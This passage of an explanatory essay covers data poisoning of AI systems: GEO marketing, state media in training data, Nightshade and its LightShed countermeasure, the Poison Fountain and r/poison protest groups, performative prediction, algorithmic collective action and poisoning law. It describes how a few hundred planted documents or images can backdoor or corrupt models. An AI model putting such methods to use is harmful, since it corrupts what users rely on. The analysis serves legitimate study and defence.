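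Commercial models behave as we would expect if they had learned from such text. In a blind test, nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders 75 percent of the time. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. These are correlations, and other differences between languages could explain part of them.

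State media make up a larger share of the training data in some languages than in others. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in a large public pretraining dataset, but 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages. Among English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets, rather than independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

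That rise is less alarming than it looks. Controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14 to about 0.18 percent of all English pages, while state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent. The sharp increase since 2024 came mainly from independent publishers blocking AI crawlers, which left controlled outlets with a larger share of the remaining articles.

### Companies that write for chatbots

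Businesses also try to influence what chatbots say about them. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing and placing content so that AI systems will find and repeat it, much as companies have long tried to rank higher in search results. Miller counts more than 50 firms that sell this service and cites a forecast that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to more than $17 billion by 2034. Hannah Perry of Demos told Euronews that the work includes creating new material for brands and editing what is already on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

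*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a 2026 post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a journalist's account of spending 20 minutes on a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The journalist had invented the competition and took first place. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini and the summaries in its search engine were repeating the ranking. Despite the post's title, the speed suggests that the systems retrieved the page when answering questions rather than learned it in training, since developers don't normally retrain a large model overnight on new web pages.

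The hot dog page, like the false stories in GDI's audit, succeeded because no other page covered the subject. A company that wants chatbots to call its product the best in a crowded market has a harder task. But GEO content stays online, and a later crawl may collect it for pretraining. Graf and colleagues' experiments suggest that such text can shift a small model's preferences between companies, although most of the shift disappeared after fine-tuning. A company that pays for a campaign to influence today's search results could therefore affect a future model without planning to.

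Honest marketing and poisoning can use the same methods, but they differ in whether the content is true and whether it hides who wrote it. A manufacturer that publishes clear specifications helps chatbots answer questions correctly. If it posts fake customer reviews, it corrupts the material chatbots use and deceives their users.

### Artists who alter their own pictures

Image generators can imitate living artists, often because developers trained them on the artists' work without asking. In response, researchers at the University of Chicago built two tools that alter a picture in ways people can barely see. Glaze, from 2023, makes it harder for a model to learn an artist's style. Nightshade, from 2024, teaches the model false associations, so that requests for one thing produce pictures of another. People have downloaded the two tools nearly nine million times, according to the University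 of Cambridge.

Nightshade's makers reported that, in controlled tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what a version of Stable Diffusion produced for a particular word. So few are enough because even a huge dataset may contain relatively few pictures of any one subject. But the researchers trained the models themselves and didn't try to detect the altered pictures the way a well-funded developer might.

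*LightShed*, a 2025 study by researchers at Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio, tried to detect and remove the changes that protection tools such as Nightshade make to pictures. Because the tools are public, the researchers could produce as many altered pictures as they liked and train a detector on them. *LightShed* reports that the detector recognised 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. The method then estimates the changes and removes them, leaving a picture close to the original. It also works on Glaze, another protection tool.

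A protection tool for the public has an inherent weakness because the companies it is meant to stop can download it too. Artists also have to choose a protection when they publish a picture, while a developer who has saved a copy can wait for a better way to remove the protection. Glaze's makers had warned that it wasn't a permanent solution.

TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes the removal method as a warning to artists and a call for better tools, arguing that the existing ones provide "only a false sense of protection". That conclusion is fair for determined developers, but perhaps too harsh for careless ones, who may not run a detector at all. Removing the protection also takes some computing time for every picture in a dataset of billions. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many of them remove it, or whether Nightshade has ever changed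 a commercial image generator.

### Protesters who want to damage AI

Poison Fountain, the service that gives website owners faulty text and code for AI crawlers, started in January 2026. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the service's website describes machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and says the group wants to "inflict damage" on it. An anonymous member told *The Register* that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. If so, they are acting as outsiders here, because they rely on crawlers rather than their access at work.

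The 564 documents that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced to sites running such tools are a tiny part of Common Crawl. A single monthly crawl contains roughly two billion pages, so even if all 564 had been in one crawl, they would have made up about one page in 3.5 million.

The group also aims to damage models generally, and dilution seems to weaken this kind of attack most, so it would need vastly more material to make a large model noticeably worse. Its faulty code might do more harm in a small, specialised dataset, particularly since one set of code filters passed most of it. No published evidence shows that the group has degraded any model in use.

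Reddit users formed a similar group, r/poison, in the same month, and it had 46,000 followers by August. Members post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that they briefly succeeded in June, when DuckDuckGo's AI summaries included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary has since been corrected. The system had almost certainly retrieved the posts rather than "absorbed" the claim, as AdNews puts it, because the summary was about a supposed event that same month.

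Reddit told AdNews that it hadn't acted against the group because the posts are clearly satire. A person reading the whole thread would probably agree, but someone who sees only a one-sentence summary, without the jokes around it, can't tell that the posts were satire.

### Is protective poisoning justified?

Supporters of Nightshade see it as self-defence. Developers have copied artists' and writers' work without permission or payment. The usual way to refuse is a file called robots.txt, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid, but it works only if the crawler obeys it. Lawsuits take years and cost more than most artists can afford. Nightshade's makers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures so expensive that paying for a licence becomes the better option. On this view, a developer can easily avoid the harm by asking the artist for permission and a clean copy.

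This argument is strongest when people alter only their own work and affect only developers who ignore their wishes. It covers Glaze and most uses of Nightshade. It may also cover a website that sends nonsense only to crawlers that disobey its instructions. It doesn't cover false claims about other people, or material meant to damage AI in general, including models built entirely from licensed data.

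The main objection is that poisoning harms users, who had no part in collecting the data. A programmer who receives insecure code and the customers whose data it exposes may never learn the cause. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of such collateral damage. Poisoning may also fail to harm the companies that protesters most want to target. Large developers can pay for filters and repeated training runs, while universities and small open projects rely more heavily on public datasets and tend to filter them less thoroughly.

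It is uncertain whether the poison works, which weakens both the objection that it harms users and the claim that it protects artists. If it doesn't work, it may leave artists worse off if they publish pictures that they would otherwise have kept offline. An artist who needs to keep a particular work out of training data is safer not publishing it in full, or putting it behind a login, though fewer people will then see it.

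The legal position is unclear and probably depends heavily on intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to transmit information in order to damage a computer without authorisation, and its definition of damage includes impairing a program or data. An artist can reply that the picture was on their own website and the company chose to copy it. A group that has said it wants to cause damage would find that defence harder to make. People who post false statements about real individuals also risk being sued for defamation, whether or not any AI system repeats the statements.

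## Are learned systems insulated from human choices?

Human choices affect systems that learn from data, which is why spammers, propagandists and protesters try to manipulate them. The belief that these systems are insulated from human choices takes three forms, each partly true: that learning from data removes human judgement, that training data is an independent sample from a fixed world, and that any one person's influence is negligible in a large enough dataset.

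### Human judgement in the data

A spam filter can sort millions of messages with nobody watching, but it still depends on decisions that people made while building it. Researchers rarely claim outright that learning removes human judgement. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) comes close when it summarises the goal of many machine learning systems as making decisions at scale, "generally without human intervention", but that describes how people use a finished system.

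Developers choose where to get the training data. According to danah boyd's *Your Data Is Being Manipulated* (2017), computer scientists have long trained models on posts from Reddit and Twitter, which both companies let them download freely, although the posts don't represent the wider public. Developers also decide how to label the data, which features to record and what to filter out. The choice of filters can greatly change what remains. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried three sets of filters on Poison Fountain's prose, one set removed nearly all of it and another only about half. Learning does remove some decisions, such as picking a neural network's features one by one, but people still choose the examples from which the network learns those features.

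Human prejudice can enter a learned system even if no developer intends it. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google showed advertisements about criminal records to people who searched for common black names. boyd explains that searchers clicked on those advertisements more often when they had looked up a black name, and Google's system learned from the clicks. The system could learn this pattern without anyone choosing it because someone had chosen to treat clicks as the sign of a good advertisement. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *The Risks and Rewards of Big Data, Algorithms, and Machine Learning* (2017), boyd said that such systems are meant to find and amplify good qualities in the past, so they amplify the past's flaws too. Hiring and police records are examples of data with such flaws.

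boyd disagrees with the many engineers who accept that raw data is biased but believe they can clean it. boyd argues that people who want to influence a system will guess what its developers plan to remove and write something else. Later tests of filters, such as Furukawa and Oprea's, support at least boyd's point that cleaning can't remove everything.

People also influence a system by what they don't write about, because this creates the data voids that Alyukov and colleagues blamed for chatbots citing Pravda sites. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018, and *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes how manipulators exploit these gaps. Most voids do no harm until many people search for the same term at once, perhaps after breaking news or after a reporter uses an unfamiliar phrase. Manipulators may then rush to publish conspiracy theories before anyone else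 has written on the subject. Others prepare in advance, and Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes people who invented terms and built a network of material around them, without trying to draw readers to any one site.

Golebiewski and boyd wrote about search engines, so most of their examples concern what a system retrieves. But a training set collected from the same web has the same gaps. Developers can't fill every gap, but they decide whether a chatbot with only one source on a subject should repeat it, add a warning or decline to answer.

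### A world that reacts to predictions

The usual theory of machine learning treats each training example as an independent draw from a source that never changes. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe this as assuming "an immutable data-generating process". This assumption lets a developer test a model on held-out examples and expect similar accuracy after release. It is reasonable for a model that classifies handwritten digits, because people don't change how they write a 7 when the model changes.

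People respond to many predictions. If a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and make the prediction less accurate. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Loan applicants may adjust their records to meet a bank's cutoff. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for cases where deploying a model changes the data it later receives.

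Suppose a navigation app predicts tomorrow's travel time on a road by repeating today's. A longer prediction keeps some drivers away, so the actual time in minutes is

45 − 0.5 × prediction

If the app predicts 20 minutes, the trip takes 35. The next day it predicts 35, and the trip takes 27.5. The day after, the trip takes 31.25, and the times eventually settle at 30. A prediction of 30 minutes leads to a trip of 30 minutes, so the app keeps predicting 30.

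Now suppose drivers react four times as strongly, and the time is 90 − 2 × prediction. A prediction of 30 would still come true, but the app will never settle there unless it starts there. If it starts at 29, the trips take 32, 26, 38 and then 14 minutes. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε measures how strongly the data responds to a change in the model, and γ and β describe the error measure. The constant γ is how sharply the error rises as the model's parameters move away from their best values, and β is how much the direction of training changes when the data changes. With squared error, γ ÷ β is 1 in this example, and ε is 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

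If people respond abruptly to predictions, there may be no prediction that comes true. Suppose an app predicts how long a trip on a certain road will take. If it predicts under 30 minutes, every driver takes the road and the trip takes 50. If it predicts 30 or more, almost nobody takes the road and the trip takes 15. Whatever the app predicts will be wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can quickly become unstable when the response has jumps like this. Such jumps are plausible wherever a decision depends on whether a model's score passes a cutoff, as in lending.

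The model on which retraining settles is called performatively stable. If D(θ) is the data that appears once the developer has deployed a model with parameters θ, the definitions are:

- A stable model, θₛ, has the lowest error of any model on D(θₛ), the data that it brings about itself.
- An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on its own data, D(θ).

A model can be bad even if retraining doesn't change it. Suppose customers repay 90 percent of loans at a low interest rate and 60 percent at a high rate, and a lender charges the high rate to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is below 80 percent. A model that predicts 60 percent for everyone will be right, because its prediction leads the lender to charge everyone the high rate. Retraining on the resulting data will give the same prediction. A model that predicts 90 percent for everyone would also be right,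 with a much lower average squared error (0.09 instead of 0.24), but a lender using the first model never offers the low rate, so it never collects the data that would reveal this.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model's predictions can match outcomes by a very demanding standard even when its error is as high as possible.

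A company can therefore improve its predictions by learning about people or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. How far it can steer them depends on its reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner repeat a rough calculation for a price-comparison site that gets 80 percent of its search visitors from Google, with 70 percent of those arriving while the site ranks in the top two results. An experiment had found that moving a top result down could reduce its clicks by up to 66 percent. With that figure lowered by a fifth to allow for second-placed results, Google could influence about 30 percent of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). Some of these inputs are assumptions, but if the effect is near that size, next year's click data will partly reflect Google's decisions.

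Much of the work on performative prediction looks for training methods that reach a stable or optimal model, but *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that this treats a basic condition of applied machine learning as a technical fault, and that institutions should keep monitoring their systems instead of seeking an equilibrium. The lender example supports the call for monitoring, because the lender's own data would not reveal the problem. The mathematics is still useful for working out when retraining will make matters worse.

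Data poisoning more directly violates the assumption that the world is fixed. A poisoner chooses examples with the training method in mind, so they are not a random sample. Frequent retraining is the standard way to handle a changing world, but it also gives the poisoner more chances to attack.

### What volume does and doesn't drown out

Even a paper on how people can influence algorithms, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), says that these systems use so much data that individuals cannot affect them by acting alone.

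More data reduces the relative effect of random errors, but it doesn't weaken a coordinated group that keeps its share of the data. If 10,000 people give a thumbs up or down by tossing a coin, one side typically wins by about 100 votes, or 1 percent of the total. With a million people, the typical margin is about 1,000 votes, or 0.1 percent. But if 1 percent of the million agree to vote the same way, they add 10,000 votes to one side, ten times the typical random margin.

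A group can succeed with a tiny share if it uses a signal that nobody else does. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied people who agree to add the same unusual mark to their own records and give those records the same label. They want the model to assign that label to any record with the mark. In the simplest case, where the company trains the best possible classifier for the data it receives, the success rate is at least

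1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ

where α is the group's share of the population and ξ is the share of ordinary records that carry the mark anyway. Suppose 100 people out of 100,000 join, so α is 0.001. If one ordinary record in 100,000 has the mark, the group succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. If 50 in 100,000 have it, the guarantee falls to about 50 percent, and at 100 in 100,000 it is almost zero. The group competes only with other records that carry the mark, so the rest of the data hardly matters. This fits the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

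Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tagged each CV with skills. When participants could change both the text and the label, fewer than 100 CVs were enough for a nearly perfect success rate. When they could change only the text, they needed a few hundred. Better-trained models were easier to influence, so a company can't count on careful training to protect it.

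The claim about individuals therefore holds for someone who contributes one ordinary record, but not for someone who publishes 250 documents or opens 100 accounts, because each contribution counts separately in a training set even if the same person made them all.

Fans of a musician could use the same approach. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) tested this on a public model from a major streaming platform by simulating fans who place a new song at chosen points in their own playlists. With as few as 60 playlists, the model recommended the song up to 25 times as often as its frequency in the training data would suggest. The published version, reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), reports that groups controlling less than 0.01 percent of the training data could get their song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs about equally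 common in that data. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same. A large multiple of a very small number may still be small, so these ratios alone don't show that fans could make a song popular.

Real groups also make mistakes. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, repeated the CV experiment with some members using the wrong mark or putting it in the wrong place. In some cases the success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to under 60. A group that made up 0.25 percent of the population, with 10 percent of members making mistakes, did better than one twice as large with 40 percent making mistakes, even though the larger group had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.3 percent of the population against 0.225 percent). The mistakes must therefore have done harm beyond wasting those members' efforts. A poisoner who runs many accounts alone avoids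 this problem, and so has an advantage over a crowd of volunteers.

Several groups may also act on the same system. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) calculated how much success each group can count on in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*. Two groups using the same mark help each other if they attach the same label to it and compete if they attach different labels. Each group can estimate its chances with only partial knowledge of the others. The calculation assumes that members are typical of the whole population before they change their data, although it can allow for some difference.

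Battiloro and colleagues cite evidence that training with differential privacy can make data poisoning harder. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies how such training affects a group's critical mass, the smallest share of the population that can achieve a given success rate. But this defence works the same way against freelancers seeking better treatment as against criminals.

### Who counts as an attacker

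Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", although planting a mark and a label is technically the same as planting a backdoor. They see freelancers who edit their own CVs as legitimately pursuing their interests on a platform whose interests differ from theirs. The distinction depends on who is acting and why, and a filter can't determine either from the data.

Albert and colleagues make this argument about attacks on machine learning in general. A face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. In 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme to make machine learning impossible to deceive, without saying who might want to deceive it. Someone who probes a credit model may be trying to cheat it, or to find out whether it uses race. These examples involve attacks on finished models, but the same question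 of motive applies to attacks on training data.

Albert and colleagues also warn that defences can lead to more surveillance. In their scenario, a state improves its face recognition each time protesters find a new disguise, and finally switches to identifying people by how they walk. Defences against data poisoning can have a milder effect of this kind, since some of the most promising rely on knowing who contributed each example. A platform that requires verified accounts for this reason also ends anonymous contributions. Albert and colleagues want vendors to refuse to strengthen systems against people whose rights are at risk, though they concede that voluntary commitments have done little to stop abuses of spyware.

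Developers therefore have to decide which outside influence to accept, and should be able to defend the decision. False reviews and planted insecure code are still unacceptable. boyd advises anyone who builds a system on data to ask who might corrupt the data and why, and to invite friendly outsiders to try.

### What the law requires

European law places the main duty on the company that provides the system. *Article 15* of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Under its fifth paragraph (reproduced by activeMind.legal), such a system must be able to withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, what it produces or how well it works. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning. These attacks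 include the poisoning of pretrained components, so a company that builds on someone else's model can't simply blame the supplier.

The law requires measures that suit the risks and circumstances, not perfect protection, as Lewis Silkin's *AI contracts* points out. This is probably unavoidable, since nobody can yet prove that a large model has not been poisoned. The wording also leaves room for argument about motive. For example, a freelancer who edits their own CV is not obviously an "unauthorised" third party exploiting a vulnerability.

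None of these duties applies yet. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Article 15 until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the amendment didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Those duties include Article 55's cybersecurity requirements for the most powerful models. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses these requirements alongside Article 15.

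The main US guidance, *AI Data Security*, is voluntary. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it in May 2025. They advise organisations to track where data came from, verify files with cryptographic hashes and authenticate changes with digital signatures. As with the image datasets, hashes can reveal that someone has changed a file, but not that its contents were false from the start.

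China regulates the content of training data more directly. Its interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to use lawful sources and take effective steps to improve the data's quality and accuracy. In a technical document issued in February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee told developers not to collect from a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. That rule could exclude a propaganda site, but 250 planted documents on a large, otherwise clean site would fall far below the limit. The committee's list of harmful content starts with violations of "core socialist values", so developers who follow the rules may have to remove accurate political reporting as well as poisoned data.
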